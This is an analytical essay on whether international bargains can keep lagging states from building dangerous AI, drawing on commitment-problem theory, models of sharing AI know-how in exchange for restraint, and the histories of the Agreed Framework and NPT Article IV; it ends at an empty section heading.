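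The model treats reputation as a fixed yearly penalty, but a state that leaves openly and by the rules may lose less trust than one that cheats. Helfer argues that following the exit procedure shows a kind of respect for international law. The model also leaves out cheating, which would let a state keep the benefit without restraining itself.

The largest omission is the state's own interest in safety. A government needs no inducement if staying makes it safer by an amount worth at least c a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two leading powers in which neither pays the other. Both gain from a lower risk of catastrophe and lower development costs, but each is tempted to advance in secret. The pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

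Even this deal has a time limit. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret project could reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later, which leaves the other side less time to respond. The deal then needs more monitoring, which costs too much after 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends the limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Gan's numbers are illustrative, and the baseline assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, an assumption many governments would not accept.

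A laggard has less reason than a leading power to stay for the sake of safety. Because it has little computing power of its own, it would face much the same risk from the leaders' systems whether it stayed or left. Like the know-how, this safety benefit would therefore not affect its decision, unless its departure was likely to make others leave too.

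## Shifting power and promises that cannot be enforced

So far the laggard's choice has depended only on its own benefits and costs. In practice each side also watches the other and can see that their positions will change. A state that cannot afford to build a dangerous system today may be able to in three years, and a leader who expects this has a reason to act sooner. Political scientists have studied this problem since the 1990s, mostly to explain why states go to war when a deal would have left both better off.

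### The peace a declining state fears

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states could in principle always find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they may still fail to reach one. They may hide their strength or resolve in the hope of better terms. They may also face a commitment problem, which can cause a war even if neither hides anything.

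Fearon's main example is preventive war. Suppose one state will be much stronger next year. It wants to promise its declining rival that it will not use this strength to demand more. Nobody can enforce that promise, and the rising state will gain by breaking it next year, so the rival does not believe it. Even if the rising state gives up everything in dispute this year, a rival that expects to lose enough later will still prefer to fight while its chances are good.

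Fearon argues that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia in 1990, for example, its control of so much oil would have given it great leverage over the American economy, though it would not have invaded the United States.

A rising state may be unable to make a credible promise of restraint even if it has no bad intentions. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power, and Russia might have liked to promise that it would not press too hard in the Balkans. Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing", because a stronger Russia would have found it easy to press a little harder whatever its original aims. He thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, but not that it caused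 the First World War by itself.

### How large the shift has to be

In 2006 Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large and fast a shift must be to rule out a peaceful division. Two states divide something worth 1 each year, and neither can bind itself to a future division. The condition uses four quantities:

- d is the discount factor, as before.
- V is the value today of everything there is to divide, now and in the future. It equals 1/(1 − d).
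- M₁(t) is what the rising state can secure for itself by fighting in year t.
- M₂(t) is what the declining state can secure by fighting in year t.

To keep the peace, the rising state must offer its rival at least M₂(t). It can hand over the whole of this year's 1. For later years its promises have a limit, because everyone knows that it can get M₁(t+1) by fighting next year and will never settle for less. The most it can credibly offer is therefore 1 + d × [V − M₁(t+1)]. If that is less than M₂(t), the declining state fights. Rearranging gives Powell's condition:

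d × M₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > V − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is how much the rising state's position improves in a year. The right side is what the two states together save by not fighting. Peaceful bargaining fails when the improvement is larger than the saving.

For example, suppose d is 0.9, so V is 10. Suppose also that war destroys a tenth of the total, leaving 9 for the winner, and that the rising state has a 30% chance of winning this year. If they fight now, the rising state can expect 2.7 and its rival 6.3. Keeping the peace would save the two states a combined 1.

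If the rising state's chance of winning goes up to 40% next year and stays there, M₁ becomes 3.6. The left side is 0.9 × 3.6 − 2.7, or 0.54, which is less than 1. The rising state can credibly offer up to 6.76, more than the 6.3 its rival could get by fighting, so they can settle. If the rising state's chance jumps to 60% instead, M₁ becomes 5.4 and the left side is 2.16. The best credible offer falls to 5.14, which is less than 6.3, so the rival fights even though war destroys a tenth of what is at stake.

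For very patient states, the condition for war simplifies to a jump of more than f/(1 − f) in the rising state's chance of winning, where f is the fraction of the total that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the total, a jump of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a fifth, the jump must exceed 25 points, and if it destroys half, no jump is large enough.

A shift can also be too slow to meet Powell's condition in any one year and still cause a war. Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow shifts can cause war if they persist, and that the war may come only after a delay. The numbers above illustrate the first point. Suppose that the rising state's chance of winning climbs by ten points a year for six years, from 30% to 90%. No single year's rise meets Powell's condition. But in the sixth year the rising state could secure 8.1 by fighting, which is worth 4.3 today.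 Lasting peace therefore leaves its rival with at most 5.7, less than the 6.3 the rival would get by fighting now.

The condition is hard to meet. In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell acknowledges that readers may doubt whether real shifts in power are ever large enough. States partly choose how strong to be, so a state that is falling behind can offset some of the change by spending more on weapons. A leading AI power can do the same by buying more computing capacity.

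In laboratory bargaining games, people behave roughly as the theory predicts. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) separates the effect of the commitment problem from that of private information. The commitment problem made conflict between players much more frequent, and when power was going to shift, private information made no significant difference. Quek also found that the commitment problem played a role in Japan's decisions before the Pacific War. Tingley reports that bargaining broke down more often when players cared more about the future, since they then had more to lose from a worse position later. In the experiments of Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), high costs of fighting almost eliminated preventive wars as long as the rising side's first offer was large enough. Laboratory players risk small sums and answer to no voters, so these experiments are better evidence for the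 theory's logic than for how often governments will follow it.

### A laggard whose alternative improves

None of this work is about AI, and applying it to a nonproliferation bargain requires deciding which side is rising. If the danger lies at a fixed level of capability, the laggard is rising, because training a model to that level keeps getting cheaper. The laggard's equivalent of fighting is to leave the deal and build the forbidden system. This is wasteful, because the laggard has to pay for the system and the leader loses the restraint it was paying for, but the option gets better for the laggard every year.

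A laggard that promises to keep today's terms for decades is therefore in the position of Russia in 1914. The promise may be sincere, but in three years the laggard will be able to threaten credibly to leave unless the leader pays more, and any government in its place would notice this. A leader who foresees the threat will pay less for the promise at the start, so the commitment problem also hurts the laggard, which cannot get what lasting restraint would be worth.

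The inducement can speed up the shift in power. Fearon discusses disputes over sources of power, where each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Finland refused partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Chips, model weights and trained engineers are similar, since they strengthen a laggard's bargaining position if it later wants better terms.

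Such transfers need not end in a breakdown. In later work, Fearon showed that if power changes smoothly with each concession, states adjust step by step without fighting, while a sudden jump in power can lead to war. Powell found that the jump must be large to cause war if war always destroys a fixed share of what is at stake. For an AI bargain, this favours delivering computing capacity in yearly instalments rather than transferring a single set of model weights that takes the recipient past a dangerous threshold.

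### A leader whose advantage is wasting

The United States faced the leader's side of this problem in early 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs and its officials knew that this would not last. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, argued that the country should use its temporary advantage to obtain lasting international control. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own or manage uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. The authority would also spread these plants among countries, so that a state that seized the ones on its own soil would not gain a decisive lead.

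The plan depended on promises that nobody could enforce. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its own programme while the Americans still had their bombs, relying on their promise to hand everything over at a later stage. Bernard Baruch, who presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Neither side would give way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

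American superiority lasted some years longer. *A "Wasting Asset"*, a 1988 article by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, examines its effect on strategy between 1949 and 1954. Trachtenberg found that American officials discussed forcing a showdown, or even starting a preventive war, before the advantage disappeared, and that such thinking was surprisingly common. Powell quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether they owed it to future generations to start a war at the best available moment. His administration rejected preventive war as a policy the following year.

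Powell treats the letter as evidence of a separate cause of war. Eisenhower seems to have believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he was troubled by having to pay for deterrence for ever. A state in that position may attack because it expects a war to cost less than permanent deterrence. The leader in an AI bargain could reason the same way about inducements. At a discount factor of 0.9, paying 1 a year for ever costs 10 in today's terms. If sanctions, a chip embargo or sabotage could reliably end the laggard's programme at a one-off cost of 6, the leader would save 4 by using them. The leader would have even more reason to use them if the laggard's price rose each year.

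A leader that prefers to negotiate would still want permanent terms now, while its offer is worth the most. The laggard, whose bargaining position is improving, would rather sign for a few years and then negotiate again. The two sides may therefore disagree about how long restraint should last even if they agree on what it is worth today.

How quickly a leader must act depends on which advantage it cares about. A leader concerned about overall strength may see no decline, because the best closed models have stayed ahead of the open ones. A leader concerned about a fixed danger, such as automated hacking, has much less time than the United States had after 1945. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, while Anthropic's head start in building software exploits lasted about five months. Governments could hardly negotiate a treaty in that time, let alone bring one into force.

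Nuclear history also suggests that rivals often wait. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that develops nuclear weapons while another watches its progress imperfectly. Without a nonproliferation deal, the watching state waits to attack until the weapon seems imminent. Because progress depends partly on luck and the watching state may misjudge it, the result can be a surprise bomb or a war over a programme that was nowhere near success. Bas and Coe report that their evidence fits this pattern, and that measures to delay programmes or improve monitoring may actually encourage states to start them. One likely reason is that a rival with more time and better information has less reason to attack a programme early.

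The last moment would be harder to identify in AI. Satellites can detect data centres but not what a company has trained inside them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that openness about frontier capabilities would probably make war less likely. It adds that a state which learned more about a rival's progress might also become more alarmed.

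The post mainly concerns the opposite case, in which the leader's power is rising. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which alone develops superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it did, other states could no longer punish it for breaking earlier agreements. They might accept a rival's superintelligence if they could be sure of sharing the gains and keeping their independence, but no promise made beforehand could assure them of that. A laggard that believed this would have reason to refuse restraint, however generous the first year's package, because it would be giving up its own programme in exchange for promises that might soon be unenforceable.

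### Paying a state not to build

States have traded away nuclear programmes, so promises about the future must be worth something. Spaniel's model of butter-for-bombs deals explains how such a trade can hold without outside enforcement. In the model, a state will not build nuclear weapons if a rival credibly threatens to attack first or if building costs too much. When neither condition holds, the rival immediately offers concessions that match what the programme would be worth, and the state immediately accepts.

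The state holds back to keep the concessions and avoid the cost of building weapons, and its rival keeps making concessions because the state would start building if they stopped. Duck of Minerva adds that the state gets more than it would if nobody thought it could build the weapons, and its rival gives up less than it would to a state that had them.

The deal depends on the state's ability to build, so losing that ability endangers it. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2016) considers a state that expects to lose its ability to build nuclear weapons. Its rival would like to promise continued concessions, but would stop making them once the threat was gone. Foreseeing this, the state may build while it still can. An AI agreement could create the same fear. If a laggard gave up its large data centres and trained no advanced models for ten years, many of its specialists would probably leave,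 and the leader would have little reason to keep making concessions to a state that no longer had an alternative to restraint.

A bargain can also fail when building becomes too easy. In Spaniel's model, a state that could build very cheaply would gain so much bargaining power that its rival might prefer to attack. Rising states can therefore benefit when the nonproliferation regime makes nuclear weapons more expensive, because the higher cost leaves room for a deal. Controls on chip exports might likewise leave room for an AI bargain, while falling training costs work against one.

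Spaniel's concessions can stay constant as long as the programme's value does. A simple calculation, loosely based on his model but with a falling cost of building, shows what an AI bargain would need. Suppose a forbidden system would be worth 100 a year to a laggard, beginning the year after it was built. It costs 900 to build in the first year and a third as much each year after that, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table gives the smallest concession that would stop the laggard from building in each year. The last column shows a fixed package worth 90 at first that loses half its value each year.

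| Year | Cost of building | Smallest concession needed | Value of the fixed package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | 300 | 0 | 45 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 33 | 67 | 11 |
| 5 | 11 | 82 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 87 | 3 |

In the first two years the state would wait even if it received nothing, because building will soon be much cheaper. In the third year, building immediately would be worth 800 to it (900 in future benefits minus the cost of 100), while waiting a year and building for 33 would be worth 780 today. The state therefore needs a concession of 20 to wait, which the package just covers. A year later it needs 67 but the package is worth only 11, so it builds.

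The leader in this example spends most when it could have had restraint for free, and has almost nothing left to offer when restraint becomes expensive. It could add money, trade or security guarantees, since Spaniel's argument doesn't require the concession to be the same kind of thing as the weapon. But the price keeps rising towards 90, which is almost as much as the forbidden system is worth to the laggard. The leader will eventually stop paying unless it would lose more than that from the system's existence.

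### Giving up future power

Fearon noted in 1995 that a rising state might avoid an attack by giving away or limiting some of its new strength. He suggested that European powers did something like this when a state that had gained territory let its rivals make gains of their own. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, formalized the idea. States in his model bargain over territory, which they value for itself, and over capabilities, such as weapons and troops, which matter only for winning wars. He proved that if they can trade capabilities freely, they never fight, no matter how large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise be. Rivals do not have to trust the rising state, because it has given up the means to demand more.

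Chadefaux gives several historical examples. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul limited the navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, whose navy was on course to overtake Britain's, scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, put the French and German industries most important for war under a joint authority. This left Germany free to grow, and the authority's monitoring would have given France early warning if Germany had begun to rearm.

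A state that accepts restraint in an AI bargain also gives up future power, but some forms of restraint give up much more than others. A state that only promises not to train large models keeps its chips and engineers, so the leader has to rely on its word. A state that moves its chips into facilities open to foreign inspectors, as Scher and colleagues propose, can no longer start a large training run quickly or in secret. This directly addresses the leader's fear, so it should earn a larger inducement. But it also weakens the threat that keeps the leader paying in Spaniel's model, so a laggard that accepts it would be wise to keep the right, and the practical ability, to take its chips back.

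Chadefaux also explains why such trades may fail, and most of his reasons apply strongly to AI. One is that states cannot hand over knowledge, training or experience. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because knowledge wins wars only when combined with material strength, and no amount of technology would make Luxembourg a military rival to Russia. This is less reassuring for AI, because better algorithms let developers reach a given result with fewer chips each year.

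Some capabilities also cannot be divided. Chadefaux gives the example of a state's first nuclear weapon. A concession over it is either too small to reassure the rival or so large that the state making it becomes the vulnerable one. It is uncertain whether AI has such thresholds. Benchmark scores mostly rise gradually, but the ability to build a complete exploit without human help is closer to all-or-nothing.

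The sources of power are often also the sources of prosperity. A state that scraps its warships can build more if its economy keeps growing, and Chadefaux doubts that China, for example, would slow its growth just to reassure its neighbours. The same data centre can run a hospital's software and train a forbidden model, so a laggard that gave up enough computing capacity to satisfy a nervous leader would also give up many of the benefits it signed the agreement to obtain. A laggard that is less patient than the leader will be even less willing to make large sacrifices now for stability later. Chadefaux finds that unequal patience alone can lead to war when benefits and power are the same thing.

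Third parties can also make negotiations over power harder or impossible. In an AI bargain, the most important third parties may be companies that release open-weight models. A leader and a laggard could agree on exactly how much capability the laggard will have in five years, and a company in a country outside the agreement could then raise the laggard's capability overnight by publishing a better model.

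## Why the supplier may stop delivering

The leader will keep renewing access only if, each time a delivery is due, delivering suits it better than stopping. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race to powerful AI in which the leader can share discoveries with a laggard that agrees to hold back. In the model, sharing know-how can keep the leader to the deal because it leaves the laggard strong enough to start racing again, while a deal based on money can fail because the laggard grows weaker. The paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022, hosted by GovAI, and no later version seems to have appeared.

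### The race

The model has two states, each with a stock of AI knowledge counted in whole discoveries. The leader starts at least one discovery ahead. In each period, which can stand for a year, both states decide whether to do research. Research costs 1, and all other costs and benefits are measured in the same unit. A year of research yields a discovery with some fixed probability. It may also cause an accident that hurts both states, whichever was responsible. Stafford and Trager use "accident" broadly, to include trading software setting off a stock market crash or terrorists learning to arm a commercial drone.

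Two states are racing to build transformative AI, defined loosely as a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Neither knows how much knowledge it takes. Each discovery by the leading state has a fixed chance of being the last one needed, which would end the race. A state that is behind has to catch up before it can win.

Both states also benefit from ordinary AI before either reaches transformative AI. The leader gets the full yearly benefit of a discovery that only it has. Once the laggard has it too, each gets half, so sharing a discovery lowers the leader's benefit every year from then on. The state that reaches transformative AI first gains a prize every year, and the other suffers a loss every year. The table shows the values in Stafford and Trager's main worked case.

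| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.95 |
| Chance that a year's research yields a discovery | 0.4 |
| Chance that the leading state's next discovery completes transformative AI | 0.1 |
| Expected yearly cost, to each state, of accidents from one state's research | 0.25 |
| Yearly benefit of a discovery | 0.9 |
| Yearly prize for winning | 1 |
| Yearly cost of losing | 4 |

A leader that researched alone would have a 4% chance of finishing each year, so it would take 25 years on average.

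### The deal and the size of the gap

Under the deal, the leader shares one older discovery for each new one it makes and the laggard does no research, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share after a discovery, or the laggard does any research, the deal ends and the two return permanently to racing. The leader does not share the discovery that completes transformative AI.

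Both sides gain from this. The leader is sure to finish first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Accidents are also less common, because only one state tries out new systems and the other receives only those that already work.

Each side is also tempted to cheat. A laggard that makes a discovery the leader already has gains 0.45 a year, worth about 8.6 in total at the time of the research. A year of research has a 0.4 chance of success, so it is worth about 3.4 to the laggard, more than the 1.25 the laggard loses by doing it, including harm from its own accidents. Without a deal, the laggard would therefore race however far behind it was.

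When the leader withholds a discovery, it keeps the 0.45 a year it would have given up by sharing, worth 9 in total. But it loses about 2.8 to accidents from the laggard's research, and another 3.9 because a laggard that does its own research learns slightly faster than one that waits for deliveries. These losses total 6.7 however far behind the laggard is, so the leader will share only if the danger of being overtaken adds at least 2.3. That danger adds about 5.5 when the laggard is one discovery behind and 3.1 when it is two behind, but only 1.7 when it is three behind, so at that gap the leader stops delivering.

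Stafford and Trager report that with a gap of 1 the laggard breaks the deal, with a gap of 2 both keep it, and with a gap of 3 or more the leader breaks it. When they lower the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, they find no gap at which both keep the deal. The next table gives approximate sizes for these incentives, calculated from their assumptions. A positive number means the state does better by keeping the deal.

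| Gap | Leader, losing costs 4 | Laggard, losing costs 4 | Leader, losing costs 1 | Laggard, losing costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | −4.1 | −1.2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | −1.7 | 5.9 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 5.8 | −1.9 | 7.8 |
| 4 | −1.3 | 7.8 | −2.1 | 8.9 |

The first pattern is called the Goldilocks effect because the laggard must be neither too close nor too far behind. Lower stakes make a deal impossible, even though the laggard, with less to lose, would gladly give up the race at any gap. The leader, who is the supplier, walks away because it no longer fears defeat enough to offer inducements to prevent it.

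The effect appears only when ordinary AI is moderately valuable. If it is worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without being offered anything. If it is very valuable, each side gains so much from its own discoveries that no deal is possible, however large the gap between them. Ordinary AI has become much more useful since 2022, which in this model makes a bargain harder for both sides to keep.

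The model has only two states, and its numbers are not estimates. Nobody knows how to count discoveries in a real AI programme, so Stafford and Trager suggest that an agreement could instead require the leader to hand over all its research up to a certain date, or to disclose particular milestones on a schedule. However research is measured, the main lesson for a negotiator is that a leader that has pulled far ahead has less reason to deliver, even if the laggard has kept every promise.

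### Why money can fail where know-how works

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out without sharing any capability. The laggard then learns nothing while the leader keeps making discoveries, so the gap widens. Each year the leader has less to fear from the laggard, so the most it would pay also falls.

Suppose a laggard ten discoveries behind would give up racing even if nobody paid it. A leader ten ahead will therefore stop paying. At a gap of nine, the laggard knows the leader's next discovery may end the payments, so it starts racing while it still has some chance. The leader expects this and does not pay at nine either. The same reasoning applies at eight and at each smaller gap, back to the first year, so the two never make the deal. This is the problem Powell described, except that here the state that promised restraint is the one losing strength.

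A single large payment does no better, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

Payments can work if discoveries are rare, because even a leader one discovery away from stopping will probably go on paying for a long time, and the laggard may be content to wait. Stafford and Trager also found cases where payments work and sharing does not. Sharing has the advantage when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still a long way off, since the laggard can then predict fairly well when the money will stop.

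The transfers that worried O'Keefe, computing capacity and trained engineers, strengthen a laggard even after it leaves the bargain, which also gives the leader a motive to keep its side. Among the options O'Keefe lists, a laggard would be wise to take capacity and training before cash, while a leader worried about being cheated would prefer to give cash first.

### Access without know-how

Stafford and Trager note that a leader could also let the laggard use its technology without learning how it works, for example through an API (an interface through which customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers). They do not model this, but it resembles a payment more than a transfer of knowledge. The laggard's services improve but its ability to build AI does not, and the gap with the leader widens. If the laggard moves its hospitals and tax offices onto the leader's models, leaving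 the deal would also hurt it more, so the leader can offer less.

API access might outlast a cash payment of the same value to the laggard, because it costs the leader less to provide. Running a model for one more customer costs much less than the access is worth to the laggard, and the leader may even charge for it. This advantage shrinks when computing capacity is scarce, because each request from the laggard then displaces one from a paying customer or the leader's own researchers.

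The leader can also switch off an API in an afternoon. The laggard would then lose the whole benefit at once, perhaps after letting its own developers go, whereas it would keep everything it had already learned if the leader stopped sending know-how. A laggard could protect itself by keeping a domestic programme running for permitted uses, or by training its own models on the API's answers, which many developers forbid.

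### When one side cannot see the other

In the basic model, each state sees what the other does. Stafford and Trager then test two versions in which one state cannot see the other's actions.

In the first case, the laggard can do research in secret. A secret discovery is of little use, so the laggard gains nothing from it until revealing it. An accident exposes the cheating and ends the deal. Deliveries continue while the cheating is hidden, so a laggard whose research goes badly never falls further behind than it was at the start. For some parameter values cheating is worthwhile, and a leader that foresees this never begins to share. For others, such as when transformative AI is many years away or accidents are likely or damaging, the laggard does better to save the cost of research and wait for the next delivery.

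In the second, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so it cannot tell when a delivery is due. The leader instead promises one discovery at fixed intervals, say every five years. This can also work if discoveries are neither too frequent nor too rare, their benefits are moderate, and each has only a small chance of completing transformative AI. But at a discovery rate of 0.4 a year, the leader has about an 8% chance of finding nothing in five years. If the laggard has caught up by then, there is nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot distinguish bad luck from a broken promise. Every such deal therefore has some chance of collapsing even if both sides are honest.

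Stafford and Trager conclude that a deal does not need perfect monitoring, but they never model the case where neither state can observe the other, which is closer to the real situation.

Secrecy also matters when nobody shares anything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Getting too far ahead of safety risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, so they may hold back without any agreement. The paper finds that this restraint is harder to sustain if new capabilities stay hidden for a time before release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Stafford and Trager's laggard has one more reason not to cheat, because it would lose its deliveries if the leader caught it.

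### What free models do to the threat

In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard can learn only by doing its own research or by receiving discoveries from the leader. The leader can therefore punish a laggard that breaks the deal by leaving it to do all further research itself. In practice, a laggard can also learn from open-weight models. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that AI spreads rapidly across borders, but argue that governments can slow it with export controls, limits on academic collaboration and, in the extreme, nationalisation. These tools work on domestic companies, but not on the Chinese companies behind most of the leading open models.

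Changing this assumption reverses the result in the worked case with a gap of 2, where the laggard was better off by 2.2 if it kept the deal. If third parties publish older discoveries on the schedule the leader would have followed, whichever state is ahead, the laggard gets the same supplies whether or not it keeps its promise. It can also race without ever falling more than two discoveries behind, so racing leaves it better off by about 9. The leader has no reason to withhold anything either, but only because withholding no longer hurts the laggard. A laggard much further behind would still not race, since it would have little chance of catching up and anything it discovered would soon have been available for free.

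This is an inference from the model that Stafford and Trager do not draw. It also assumes that open models fully replace the leader's deliveries, which depends on how old the shared research is. If open models trail the frontier by four months, a leader that shares everything more than a year old offers almost nothing. Sharing everything more than a month old would still leave the leader something to withhold, but a gap that small may tempt the laggard to race.

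The Austrian research institute oiip, in *The Great AI Game*, also thinks that second-tier states have access to near-frontier AI mainly because open models keep catching up within months. It says this may not last, because some firms are trying to protect their lead while others are trying to copy them cheaply. In Gan's model, knowledge leaks from the leader to the follower without anyone's permission, and Gan estimates that a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress this way. That figure follows from Gan's assumptions about how long catching up takes, and nobody has measured it. If it is roughly right, refusing to share would remove only a small part of what a follower learns. The leader would slow the follower more by stopping its own research, because the leak in Gan's model shrinks to nothing as the follower catches up.

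Free models could, however, help a deal based on money. Such deals break down because the gap widens until the leader no longer needs to pay. If free models hold the gap at two discoveries, the laggard remains a threat and the leader still has a reason to pay. In the worked case with free diffusion, the laggard would need at least 0.8 a year to stay out, and a race would leave the leader worse off by the equivalent of about 2 a year. Any payment between those amounts would suit both of them every year. The leader would have to pay for as long as it wanted restraint, though, and it would need a way to check that the laggard was keeping its promise.

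### Oil every year, and reactors that never came

The United States tried a bargain of this kind with North Korea in 1994. Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea froze the reactors and the reprocessing plant that could have supplied it with plutonium, and promised to dismantle them eventually. According to KEDO, the United States promised in return to build two light-water reactors and to supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. KEDO was the consortium that the United States, Japan and South Korea set up to carry out the deal. The text of the agreement, which appears in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework*, describes the oil as making up for the energy lost through the freeze. The oil was thus meant to offset North Korea's losses each year, while the main reward, the reactors, would come years later.

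The oil mostly arrived, though often late. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) counted 1.9 million tons delivered by the end of July 1999, nearly four years' supply at the full rate, costing about $222 million. Shipments were irregular in the first three years because money was short. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-652*, from the 1997–98 Congress, the opening senator complained that KEDO was $47 million in debt and behind on its deliveries. North Korea had responded by starting maintenance work on its plutonium separation plant.

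This is the laggard's threat, which the freeze had left intact. According to the Congressional Research Service, American contributions to KEDO rose from $25 million in 1997 to $50 million in 1998 and $65.1 million in 1999. Congress may have had other reasons to pay more. But neither government behaved like the states in Stafford and Trager's model, which abandon a deal for good after one missed delivery.

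The reactors went much worse. The first was due in 2003, but the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2002) called progress very slow, and the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* put the earliest realistic date at 2008. The Clinton administration considered replacing one of the two reactors with a conventional power station (Congressional Research Service, 2001), partly because the yearly oil bill had risen to an estimated $100–120 million. According to NTI, North Korea wanted compensation for the electricity it was losing to the delays and warned that the agreement might collapse.

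The Agreed Framework collapsed in the autumn of 2002. In October the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, which is another route to a bomb. KEDO stopped its oil deliveries from December. North Korea then restarted its frozen facilities, expelled the international inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. KEDO suspended work on the reactors at the end of that year and ended the project on 31 May 2006.

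Each side says the other broke the deal first. The leaders of the United States, Japan and South Korea declared that the enrichment programme violated the Agreed Framework, the NPT and two other agreements. KEDO blames the end of the reactor project on North Korea's continued failure to take agreed steps. When North Korea announced the restart, the White House replied that it would not "bargain or offer inducements" to make the country honour agreements it had already signed (reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Statement on Nuclear Facilities & Selected Reaction, December 12-13*).

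The Acronym Institute's *North Korea Nuclear Crisis* reports the North Korean foreign ministry's claim in October 2002 that the American envoy had produced no evidence of enrichment. The ministry also said that after eight years the Americans had only prepared the site for the reactors. It said they had promised normal relations and security, but had kept up sanctions and threatened a nuclear attack. The Institute's *Time to Decide Who Is to Blame for the Collapse* (2002) reproduces a November statement in which the ministry called the oil the only part of the deal the United States had observed, and said that the oil had now stopped too.

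Both complaints may be justified. The reactors were already years late when the enrichment dispute began. If the American account is right, North Korea was also building a second route to the bomb while the oil was still arriving. The laggard cheats in the same way in the version of Stafford and Trager's model with secret research, where it keeps collecting deliveries in case its own work fails.

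In its October statement, the ministry also raised the possibility that the Americans had signed in bad faith, expecting North Korea to collapse before they had to deliver. The ministry offered no proof and had reason to blame someone else, but any laggard has reason to suspect the same when the main reward comes last. Late rewards of the kind Ray describes protect the supplier, but they also give it years to change its mind. In this case, a new American president took office before the reactors were built.

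The oil given to North Korea contained no secret technology, and anyone with money could buy the same product on the world market. It was still useful as an inducement for eight years because North Korea got it free, used it up and needed more. Computing time has some of these qualities, unlike a copy of last year's model, because a state that runs its public services on AI needs a fresh supply every year.

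## The open-ended promise in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT offers its members something much less definite than the two reactors and yearly tonnage of oil specified in the Agreed Framework. According to the text on the UN disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the first paragraph of Article IV protects "the inalienable right of all the Parties" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they respect the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. In the second paragraph, the parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for those purposes. Those able to do so also agree to help develop peaceful uses, especially in states without nuclear weapons.

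### No list and no end date

Article IV does not name a technology, a quantity or a final delivery date, so a state that joined in 1970 could ask for help with the reactors of 1990 on the same terms as with the reactors of 1970. The equivalent in an AI bargain is renewed access.

Article V, unlike Article IV, promised a specific benefit. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and free trapped gas with nuclear explosions, and Article V promised states without nuclear weapons the benefits of such explosions at low cost. The United States gave up its programme in the 1970s, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibited all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. In 2000 the NPT's members agreed to interpret Article V in the light of that ban, which left nothing to deliver. Article IV still covers reactors, medical isotopes and any peaceful nuclear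 technology invented later.

The vague wording also makes a broken promise hard to prove. A state that received no reactor cannot show that a fuller exchange was "possible", because Article IV does not set an amount or make any particular supplier responsible. The vagueness was partly deliberate. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* recounts that several governments wanted to oblige the owners of nuclear technology to hand over specific information and materials, but the other negotiators rejected these proposals. An AI agreement that promised "the fullest possible access" to frontier models would not go out of date, but a leader could likewise deliver very little and still claim to have complied.

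### How the promise entered the treaty

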